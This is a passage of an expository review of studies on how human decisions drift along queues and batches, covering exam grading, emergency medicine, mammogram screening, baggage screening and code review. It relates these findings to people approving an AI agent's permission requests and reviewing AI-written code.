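*Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 14,658 oral exam grades given by 76 professors at the University of Lausanne's law school between 2018 and 2021. Professors examine students one after another. The administration schedules the exams centrally, and the researchers consider slot assignment effectively random. Grades run from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark, and averaged 4.8.

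The professors' grades barely changed with a student's position in the day's running order when the analysis controlled for degree program (a slope of −0.0001 per position). Without that control, it looked as if the professors became harsher as they tired. Grades fell by 0.0048 on average with each later position (p = 0.058), and the decline was most visible from about the 22nd student onward.

The decline in grades came from the mix of exams. First-year bachelor's students scored almost a full grade lower than master's students, and bachelor's exams made up a much larger share of the late positions. Suppose master's students average 5.2 and their exam days end after 12 students, while bachelor's students average 4.4 and their days run to 25. With equal numbers of each kind of day, the average grade is 4.8 at position 10 and 4.4 at position 20, even though professors grade the same way throughout.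 Assigning slots at random within each program did not prevent this, because the programs had queues of different lengths.

After the final analysis also adjusted for each student's general ability, each professor's severity, the course and the date, the slope was +0.0010, with a standard error of 0.0014. Even at the lower end of the 95% interval, a student examined twentieth instead of first would lose less than 0.04 of a grade.

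With all the controls included, grades rose by about 0.009 per position before the lunch break, or nearly a tenth of a grade over ten students, and changed little after it. This is the opposite of the pattern in the parole study, and Bergonzoli and colleagues conclude that hunger can't explain it. Decision fatigue could still be defended on the grounds that generous grades are easier to give because they avoid arguments, but similar reasoning could fit almost any result.

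Examining may have kept the professors more attentive than approving requests would, because they had to ask questions and respond to the answers. Grades also depend on the student, who may have had more time to revise or to get nervous before a late-morning exam. Nobody independently marked the answers to check whether the late grades were less accurate.

### Workload at the moment of decision

A person can be overloaded without having made many decisions. Emergency physicians treat several patients at once, and the number rises and falls unpredictably during a shift. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to separate current workload from time at work, with records of 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco.

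They predicted how demanding each patient would be from information available before a physician was involved, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's rating. A physician's load at any moment was the total predicted demand of the other patients she had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. Using predictions avoids a circular measure, because a physician who orders many tests would otherwise seem to have harder patients. The number of patients accounted for 86% of the variation in load, and their complexity accounted for the rest.

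The analysis then compared each physician with herself at the same point in a shift, controlling for the hours since the shift began, the hours until it ended, the time of day and the load from earlier in the shift. The hours remaining matter because people change their behavior when they are about to go home. Handel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Chan, which found that emergency physicians near the end of a shift take on fewer patients and spend more on each.

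When load was one standard deviation higher, physicians ordered about 4% more diagnostic tests at a time. They ordered about 7% more of the 25 most common tests and 5% fewer of the other tests. They also spent 7% less time on each edit to a patient's notes. Medication orders, which the researchers expected to need less thought, did not change. The first tests were also very slightly worse at narrowing down the possible diagnoses.

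Load had a much larger effect on the decision to admit a patient to the hospital. A physician was 28% more likely to admit a patient when her load was in the busiest tenth of its range than when it was in the quietest tenth. The additional patients were healthier than those physicians usually admit, and about half as likely to have the second-highest triage rating. Handel and colleagues suggest that busy physicians know less about each patient and admit more of them to be safe. Crowding doesn't seem to be the reason, since the department was seldom close to capacity.

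Some of this may be good time management, since the results of standard tests ordered immediately can arrive while the physician sees another patient. Load had no measured effect on readmission within 30 days, and the data were inconclusive on whether it affected deaths. Still, the extra admissions of healthier patients look like a rise in false alarms.

The physicians' shift toward common tests is what rational inattention predicts when thinking takes more effort. The Swedish nurses showed no such shift toward their usual ratings after 6.5 hours at work. The opportunity-cost theory could explain both results, because under it the effort of thinking depends on what else needs attention at the time, not on how many decisions a person has already made. These were different professions with different tools, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the theory is right, a reviewer could judge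 the first request in a queue badly if eight agents and her own half-finished work were competing for her attention, and judge the thirtieth well if she had nothing else to do.

### How one case affects the next

Even a reviewer who never tires may judge a case differently because of the one before it. The best-known evidence is a 2016 paper by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue on asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. According to Bergonzoli and colleagues, all three groups showed negative autocorrelation, meaning that a decision one way made the opposite decision more likely next time. The usual explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after approving one loan they expect the next application to be worse.

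Research on queue position can completely miss the effect of one decision on the next. For example, a hypothetical loan officer approves 60% of applications overall, 57% of those that follow an approval and 64.5% of those that follow a refusal. Her approval rate would be the same at every position in the queue, because 0.6 × 57% + 0.4 × 64.5% = 60%, but an applicant's chance of approval would be 7.5 percentage points higher after a refusal than after an approval.

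The gambler's fallacy could be particularly harmful when cases do come in streaks. An agent that has misunderstood its task may request several damaging actions in a row. A reviewer who has just refused one should be more suspicious of the next, but the fallacy would make her less suspicious.

In the Lausanne data, students if anything got higher grades when the three students before them had done well, so the grades did not alternate in this way. Without controls, a rise of one grade in the average of those three went with a rise of 0.46 in the next student's grade. The increase fell to 0.29 after controlling for program and to 0.05 with all the controls. Most of the resemblance therefore came from neighboring students taking similar exams with the same professor. The rest might be a real influence of one grade on the next or reflect similarities that the controls missed.

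Experiments can isolate the effect of case order by randomizing it. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople. In the first, each person ruled on applications from two hospital patients, one with multiple sclerosis and one with depression, who wished to die and donate their organs. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% of participants granted it. When it followed the depression case, which most people refused, only 39% did, a shift toward the earlier judgment.

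The second study found an effect in the opposite direction. Participants acted as jurors in two cases of starving sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one, the crew had drawn lots and the captain had lost. In the other, the captain and mate had secretly chosen the apprentice and killed him in his sleep. People who had already considered the lottery case rated the apprentice's killing less reasonable (36 out of 100) than people who saw it first (52). A third study repeated this result, with 71% of participants convicting when they saw only the apprentice's case and 92% when they saw it after the lottery case.

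One case in each pair changed much more than the other, and Troop and Lagnado can't fully explain why. A wish to be consistent would explain the hospital result but not the sailor result. They suspected that the fairer case had reminded people that drawing lots was possible. But when a prosecutor pointed this out in the third study to participants who hadn't judged the other case first, the conviction rate hardly changed (75%).

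These studies used pairs of dramatic moral dilemmas, so they can't show how large such effects would be among dozens of routine requests, or whether professionals would resist them. But they show that the influence can run in either direction, depending on which cases are adjacent, and that it appears by the second decision, long before anyone could be tired. People are also poor at noticing it. When Troop and Lagnado asked participants in the second study whether their first decision had affected their second, 61% did not think it had.

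## Screening mammograms and baggage in batches

Records from courts, clinics and exam rooms can show that decisions drift along a queue, but seldom which decisions were wrong. In breast cancer screening, biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most of the mistakes. Specialists read breast X-rays (mammograms) in long batches and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. About one woman in a hundred has cancer. Passing a case is the routine answer, as approving is for permission prompts, and in both jobs harm gets through when the routine answer is wrong. Screening is therefore a closer parallel to permission prompts than parole is, because the easy answer in parole cases was to refuse.

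### Reversing the second reader's order

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Both readers normally take a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, they are both less attentive to the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, tested whether pairs of readers find more cancers when the second reads the batch in reverse order.

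The trial covered almost 1.2 million women, 46 screening centers and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches, with a median size of 35 women, to be read by two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader going in reverse could not tell which group the batch belonged to.

To see why this might help, suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 70% in the second, the two readers' misses are independent, and disagreements always end in the right decision. If both read in the same order, the pair catches 99% of cancers in the first half and 91% in the second, or 95% overall. If they read in opposite orders, every woman gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and the pair catches 97%. They also disagree more often, because the fresh reader flags cancers that the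 tired one misses.

None of this happened:

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women found to have cancer | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Cases on which readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The team had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the interval excludes a benefit that large. Reversing the order also didn't help with the first and last five cases in a batch, where any difference in alertness between the two readers should have been greatest. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centers where this was impossible.

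However, the comparison is a weak test of whether individual readers get worse. In the example above, each reader's detection rate falls by 20 percentage points, yet reversing the order gains the pair only two, because two readers already cover for each other. Since only about 1% of women have cancer, those two points would add just 0.02 percentage points to the share of women found to have it, which is well inside the trial's interval. (The gain would be larger if tired readers missed mainly a few hard cancers.)

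The first readers' own decisions are more informative. In an analysis the team had not planned in advance, a first reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost identical for the first and fortieth cases in a batch (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women that reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the two readers' extra early recalls involved different women. If they had involved the same women, reading in opposite orders would have made the readers disagree more. The extra recalls were probably idiosyncratic reactions to slightly unusual images, which would also explain why they turned up no additional cancers.

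### Two hundred cases without a break

A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a slower decline might not have shown up in the trial. In practice, many readers go straight on to the next batch. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined these consecutive batches into sessions that ended only when a reader had entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. They analyzed data from 1,069,566 women in the trial. By then they knew of 2,046 cancers diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening, as well as the 8,761 found at screening. Readers had missed some of the later cancers, so the team could estimate sensitivity, the proportion of cancers that readers detect.

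Neither the number of cancers found nor the detection rate changed clearly over 200 cases. The readers sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 61 seconds by the hundredth case and 55 by the two-hundredth. Their recall rate also fell, from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the fortieth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. In a program that screens two million women a year, that drop would mean 28,400 fewer unnecessary recalls.

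The trial's design rules out a change in the mix of cases as the cause of the drift, a possibility that weakens most of the court and clinic records. Where the two readers worked in opposite directions, the same women's mammograms came early for one reader and late for the other, yet recall rates and reading times fell with position in both directions. The pattern also held when the team compared only sessions above a given length, so it is unlikely that long sessions simply belonged to quicker, more lenient readers.

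"No clear change" is still consistent with a modest decline in cancers found. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. From the tenth case to the two-hundredth, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 7%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

### The Norwegian result

In the Norwegian study *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a decline. They analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and defined a batch as a run of readings with no gap of 15 minutes or more.

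Short and long batches did not contain similar women, so Backmann and colleagues' raw figures are not a fair test of batch length. Radiologists flagged 90% of the known cancers in batches of 2 to 40 women but only 84% in batches of more than 120. When a radiologist read a single case and then stopped, the woman had cancer about 5% of the time, more than ten times the usual rate. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers or first readers sometimes warned a colleague about a suspicious case, and the colleague then read it first. Similarly, the person responsible for an agent might open the most alarming request as soon as it arrives and leave the rest for later.

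The team therefore dropped the first three positions in each batch and modeled the rest, adjusting for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists. The table gives the model's estimates and the values of d′ and c calculated from them using the signal detection formulas.

| Position in batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
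| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

(The first column of percentages is too high throughout, because the study could not count cancers that both radiologists missed.)

On these figures, the radiologists remained as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue after 300 cases as after ten. They became more reluctant to flag anything, which is also the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement in laboratory studies. At position 300, a radiologist flagged 0.6 fewer cancers and 21 fewer healthy women per 1,000 readings than at position 10. This change was an improvement only if missing a cancer is less than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm, and few patients would agree that it is. However, the second radiologist would have caught some of the missed cancers.

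The results of the English and Norwegian studies differ less than their conclusions. In Norway, the number of cancers flagged fell by about 10% between the tenth and two-hundredth cases, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, which is well within the English study's interval. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favor the same explanation for both countries, a rising threshold combined with shorter searches. They suggest that English readers initially recall women on such slight evidence that they can become stricter without missing many more cancers. In Norway, faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers flagged.

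The Norwegian data are purely observational, and warnings about suspicious cases may have left fewer or subtler cancers for later in the batch, even after the first three positions. The English evidence on position is therefore stronger, but it does not establish that detection stays level, because a small decline fits both sets of data.

Advice on batch length is therefore unsettled. European guidelines from 2006 stated, mainly on the basis of expert opinion, that performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann and colleagues tentatively suggest batches of 60 to 70, while the English team would let readers continue to 200 if they wish. There is more agreement that reading in batches is better than reading single cases between other tasks. Two 2005 studies cited by Backmann and colleagues found that uninterrupted batch reading lowered recall rates without affecting the number of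 cancers found.

### Airport screeners and the 20-minute limit

Airport security officers who search X-ray images of baggage work much faster than mammogram readers and almost never meet a real bomb. European rules make them stop or change tasks after 20 minutes. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), this limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

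To test it, they randomly assigned screeners at one international airport to either the usual 20-minute sessions or sessions of up to an hour, and followed them for four months. Forty-one screeners completed enough sessions to be included. The long-session group detected 85.5% of test items and the control group 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the detection rate fell clearly only when screeners processed many images per minute. The share of bags they sent for a manual search fell regardless of how fast they worked.

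Two limitations make this result less reassuring. Screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the people viewing the late images were disproportionately those who still felt able to continue. The detection analysis also used only 6,332 test items, too few to rule out a small decline at an ordinary pace.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, analyzed 642,035 test items shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection fell during sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster at a higher pace, but the change was tiny. For a screener who catches 87% of test items, one standard deviation more time on task lowers the rate by about 0.3 percentage points. By comparison, a screener one standard deviation below average in skill would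 catch about 80%.

An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), with sessions of up to 30 minutes, found a steeper decline at high speed. Buser and colleagues report that when screeners processed more than 5.4 images a minute, or one about every 11 seconds, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so misses roughly doubled. At lower speeds, detection held steady. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of an agent's requests is working well below that rate, and one who spends four seconds is well above it, although a bag and a shell command may need different amounts of time.

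None of these studies randomly assigned pace, and it depends partly on the screener. A screener who has stopped searching carefully gets through more images per minute, so high speed could be a result of poor attention as well as a cause. Latscha and colleagues found that screeners spent less and less time on the images in which they missed something, while the time they took to make a correct detection hardly changed. That suggests the screeners were giving up the search sooner. The researchers favor a theory that people do this to save mental effort before it runs out, which resembles Baumeister's later view that people ration their energy.

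### Measuring detection with fake threats

These studies were possible because airports place test items in the queue. Threat image projection superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. It also alerts screeners when they have missed a fake. Airports can use the fakes to measure how often screeners detect threats, and to give them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The fakes also counteract the prevalence effect, because screeners see threats more often.

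Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how far airports can trust the resulting scores, using 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 fakes per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as ordering extra training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which took between 357 and 728 fakes. Because the airport put fakes in 2.9% of images, a screener had to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 fakes.

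The required number rose over the four years because screeners got better at finding the fakes. Once nearly all screeners score above 90%, the differences between them are too small to measure well. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had merely learned to recognize the stored images.

Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they caught real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. A screener's odds of catching the item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on the fakes. But screeners caught a smaller share of the covert items (79%) than of the fakes, so an airport whose screeners find 90% of fakes should not expect them to find 90% of real weapons.

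In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report a simulation in which 83 screeners more easily detected fake threats that lay at an odd angle to the surrounding objects. About one image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

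Fakes can also create false confidence. When a screener flags a bag and the system responds that no fake is present, the screener may assume that the bag is safe, even though it could contain a real threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well. The airports' data also contained no usable false alarm rate, because many of the bags that screeners reject do contain something forbidden, such as a large bottle of water. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the small declines at airports come from a higher threshold for rejecting bags or from a weaker ability to recognize threats.

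### Why experts hold up, and what approvers lack

Training is probably part of the explanation for the mammography results. English readers must be accredited, read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test, while people approving an agent's actions usually have no comparable preparation. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian radiologists and the airport screeners were also professionals. It probably does more to raise people's initial performance than to stop them from drifting.

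The same seems true of feedback. Mammogram readers in England also work in the clinics that assess recalled women, and their centers review missed cancers every month. Those results arrive long after a batch is over, so they can't correct a reader's judgment during it. Airport screeners get feedback within seconds, and their detection still slips a little. Feedback may still teach people how suspicious to be in the first place, and approvers get very little of it.

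Control over the pace is the explanation that best fits the evidence. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and the declines at airports were mostly among people working fast. Approvers also control their pace, at least in principle, but they may feel rushed when an agent sits idle waiting for approval, much as screeners do when passengers are lining up. When the screeners in Latscha's study worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, they missed 8.7% fewer test items. The room had less noise and less pressure from passengers, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

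Freedom to take breaks appears less important, at least within the first hour. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional screeners worked on a simulation for an hour, either with regular ten-minute breaks or without any. Performance did not decline in either group, but the breaks reduced distress. Approvers can generally stop when they like, so they are at little disadvantage in this respect.

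The remaining possibility is that readers learn to see cancer better as they go through a batch, but they are more likely settling back into a familiar threshold. Learning would explain why false recalls fell with no clear loss of cancers, as the practice account of a queue predicts. But skill should last through a short break, and English readers' recall rate rose again after one. It started at about 4.7% after pauses of 20 minutes or more and at 5% after a night away. An approver can settle in the same way only if the requests are as alike as mammograms, but an agent may ask to edit a file, send an email and delete a database in the same batch.

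A rising threshold is also riskier for people who rarely refuse anything. Between positions 10 and 300, the Norwegian radiologists' threshold rose by 0.25 and their detection rate fell by about six percentage points. For an equally skilled reviewer of agent actions (d′ of 2.8) who starts with a threshold of 1.2, like Reviewer B in the earlier example, the same rise would cut the detection rate from 58% to 48% and prevent only about one false alarm in every 400 harmless requests.

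## Code review and the size of the change

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change before it joins the main program. A change can be one line or several thousand, whereas a mammogram reader's cases are all about the same size. A mistake in one file may also be visible only to someone who has read another, while one woman's mammogram reveals nothing about the next woman's. Research on code review therefore helps with two questions about batches: how much material a person can judge well at once, and whether the parts that come last get less attention.

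The best-known advice on how much code to review at once is no more than 200 to 400 lines. It comes from a 2006 study that could not measure how many defects its reviewers missed.

### The Cisco study

In May 2006 a company called Smart Bear Software finished a ten-month study at Cisco Systems. Fifty developers working on MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product, reviewed every change before it went into the codebase, which came to about 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. They used Smart Bear's own review program, Code Collaborator, which recorded the size of each change, the time people spent on it and the defects they logged. The company's summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, gives three rules that programmers still repeat:

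- Review fewer than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes of more than 200 lines.
- Read fewer than 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers also found fewer defects per thousand lines.
- Stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The summary derives the third rule partly by combining the other two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. It adds that concentration is generally known to fade after 60 to 90 minutes. A blog post about the full results, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, reports that they also included a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. But the reviewers decided how long to spend, so the long reviews were probably of long or difficult changes. Vigilance experiments give no reason to expect a turning point at one hour, because most of the decline in them occurs within about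 the first 30 minutes.

Smart Bear had a product to sell, and it still promotes the rule in *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, which advertises that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. This commercial interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but the evidence is thinner than 2,500 reviews would suggest. According to the blog post, the analysts did not fully trust the defects logged in the program, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted the defects themselves. They found none in 61% of those reviews, so the conclusions about defects rest on the roughly 117 that had any. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a request for a clearer comment could count as one.

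### What defects per thousand lines can show

Suppose a reviewer finds four defects in every change. Her rate is 40 defects per thousand lines on a 100-line change and 5 on an 800-line change. Whether she did worse on the larger change depends on how many defects it contained, which was unknown in the Cisco study.

| | 100-line change | 800-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4 | 4 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 40 | 5 |
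| Detection rate if both changes have 50 defects per 1,000 lines | 80% (4 of 5) | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Detection rate if the larger change has only 5 per 1,000 lines | 80% (4 of 5) | 100% (4 of 4) |

Counting defects found per thousand lines also favors small changes whenever reviewers find anything. One defect in a ten-line change gives a rate of 100 per thousand lines, and an 800-line change would need 80 defects to match it.

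Even if reviewers do miss more in large changes, the curve can't show why. They may run out of time. At 15 defects an hour, the rate Smart Bear says to expect, finding four defects takes 16 minutes, so a reviewer who spent 16 minutes on every change would produce the scores in the table without getting tired. Fatigue could also produce them, if she spent two hours on the 800 lines but found nothing after the first 16 minutes. Or large changes may contain more routine code. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that a high defect density points to risky code, which people then review with extra care. If developers tend to change risky code a few lines at a time, defect density will fall as changes get larger, even if reviewers don't tire.

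The study's results on speed are hard to reconcile with the first rule, but they don't settle the matter. Defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. According to the blog post, the study found no correlation between the size of a change and the number of lines people read per hour, and it described defects found per hour as constant. If neither depended on size, defects per line could not depend on it either. But the evidence for a constant rate was that 94% of reviews yielded fewer than 20 defects an hour, a range that includes reviews that yielded none and allows a lot of variation.

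Smart Bear also interpreted low defect density in opposite ways. For large changes, it took low density as a sign that reviewers were missing defects. In about 15% of reviews, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found very few defects in these changes. Here Smart Bear decided that the programmers had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It tested this interpretation by reading 300 annotated reviews, and found many reviewers who argued with the notes or were clearly thinking about other parts of the code. The blogger still suspected that a confident explanation makes reviewers less inclined to disagree, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines.

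### A newer figure that doesn't hold up

One figure from the online textbook page *Modern Code Review* should not count as support for the 400-line rule, because the abstract of the paper it cites mentions neither the defects that reviewers caught nor the number of lines in a change. According to the page, a study of 212,687 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can discuss before someone merges them into the codebase) found that reviewers detected 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. The page cites Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues (2025), *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*. The abstract of that paper describes an AI system that scored the quality of pull requests against six software engineering competencies.

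Even an accurate figure of this kind would only show where reviewers found defects. If 70% of new code arrived in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, about 70% of detected defects would be there even if size had no effect on detection.

The share of review comments that concern defects causes similar confusion. *Modern Code Review* puts it at 14% to 25% and concludes that reviewers mostly do things other than find defects. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the detection rate can't be inferred from this share. If a reviewer caught every defect and made five style comments per defect, only 17% of the comments would concern defects.

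### Defects in the first and last file

Researchers who plant defects themselves know how many there are to find. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) did this in *First Come First Served* to test whether a file's position in a change affects how well people review it. GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, lists changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

Across 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after controls for lines added and deleted, the number of commenters, and whether the file was a test. This is only weak evidence about attention, because a reviewer who sees the same naming mistake in five files may mention it only in the first.

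In the experiment, 106 people, about two thirds of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files online. The researchers had planted two defects in it without telling them. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping rate. For each person, the researchers randomly chose which defect appeared in the first file and which in the last.

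| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected the discount defect (p = 0.011) but had no significant effect on the missing "break" (p = 0.35). With only about 50 people in each group, though, the nine-point gap for the missing "break" is compatible with a true difference of zero or of 25 points, so the experiment can't show that position affects the two defects differently.

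Each person had one defect in each position, so the results can also be combined. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

The first file was on people's screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, a drop of 29%. Detection of the two defects combined fell by a similar proportion, from 57% to 40%. This suggests that people missed more in the last file because they spent less time on it, not because they read less effectively per minute. The evidence is weak, since a file can be on the screen while nobody is reading it.

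The whole change had fewer than 300 lines, within Smart Bear's limit, but reviewers still did worse on the last file. After the team revealed the defects, 73% of participants said that the file's position had not influenced whether they found the discount defect, and 76% said the same of the missing "break".

### Later bug fixes

An experiment with one small change can't show how much a file's position matters in ordinary work. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for an effect of position in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden defect if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden defect, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth. The average positions of files with and without hidden defects differed by only 0.04 standard deviations.

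Even that small difference may not be due to position. Every thirtieth file comes from a pull request with at least thirty files, and the rate for pull requests with twenty or more files was above 59% overall. Most of the rise could therefore come from the mix of sizes, much as the apparent decline in Lausanne's exam grades came from the mix of degree programs. The measure is also crude. More than half of all files counted as defective, and a bug fix in a file's next change may have nothing to do with what an earlier reviewer saw.

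The rate fell from above 60% for pull requests with two or three files to 35% for those with ten, then rose to above 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. That is plausible, but a dip this deep could also reflect the kinds of change that happen to involve ten files. The team warns against treating ten as an ideal number.

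Their analysis of comments is more useful. Each additional file in a pull request lowered by 8.7% the odds that any given file received a comment. If a file in a five-file pull request had a 20% chance of a comment, it would have about a 9% chance in a fifteen-file one. The expected number of files with comments would rise only from 1 to about 1.4, with three times as many files to read. Reviewers seem to have a limited amount of effort for each pull request and to spread it more thinly over larger ones. If so, even the first file in a large change gets less attention than it would in a small one.

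### Speed, memory and order

Smart Bear's other advice is about reading speed. *Modern Code Review* cites a 2009 study by Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk for the claim that people who review more than about 500 lines an hour miss architectural details. Their data came from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers log their own time and defects. The logs include defects found after a review, so they can show what the review missed, which the Cisco data could not. But developers choose their own speed, so slow reviewers may also be careful in other ways. The studies of baggage screeners have the same problem.

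Fregnan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues, people with a larger working memory were better at finding delocalized defects. A reader can recognize these defects only by combining code from different places. Working memory made little difference for other defects. According to *Modern Code Review*, Baum's team could not reliably conclude from another experiment that the order of the parts of a change affects how efficiently people review it.

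That result is compatible with the effect of file position. Moving one file up the list moves another down, so a new order can change which defects people miss without changing how many. Order would matter more if the files at the bottom of the list were much riskier than the rest.

Splitting up a change is another way to reduce what a reviewer has to remember. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers raised fewer false alarms when a change with several purposes was divided into separate changes. This supports separating unrelated work, but not splitting related work just to keep reviews short, which could separate lines that a reviewer needs to compare.

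### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI has increased the amount of code that people are asked to review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, then merged more pull requests, and the increase lasted. Individual changes can also get larger. The blog post *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that the median pull request in its author's data grew from 66 to 210 lines and the average from 232 to 817. The author infers that reviews have become less thorough, but bases this partly on the Cisco study.

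People also seem to get through AI-assisted changes quickly. In *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025), pull requests took a median of 9 hours to resolve when developers had used GPT models and 23 hours when they hadn't. The review itself took 33% less time with GPT. Salerno and colleagues cite another study in which pull requests with an AI co-author were merged faster than purely human ones, with fewer comments and reviews. *Modern Code Review* cites an analysis of 567 pull requests that Claude Code generated for open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and nearly 55% went in without further changes.

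These merge rates don't establish that reviewers approve AI-written code without checking it carefully. Developers may use AI mostly for simple tasks, and whoever submits an agent's work may have already checked it and corrected the mistakes. A high merge rate is no more informative than a high approval rate for permission prompts. A better test would plant defects in code, tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that an AI wrote it, and count the defects each group missed.

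In an eye-tracking study that Salerno and colleagues describe, developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model and changed their reviewing strategy for it, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behavior also differed from what they said they intended to do. They might have looked longer because they were being more careful or because they found the code harder to follow. Finding out whether the extra time helped would require counting the defects they missed.

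AI can also write the explanation that comes with a change. Mariotto and colleagues asked 38 software professionals to rate descriptions of pull requests. When a model had first degraded a human description and then improved it, they rated the result higher than the original, largely because it was clearer and better structured. When the model improved the original directly, they had no significant preference, and some complained of a generic "AI tone". These ratings don't show whether a clearer description helps reviewers find defects. It might tell them where to look, or it might make them less inclined to question the change, as the blogger suspected had happened in the Cisco data.

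### From one large change to forty small approvals

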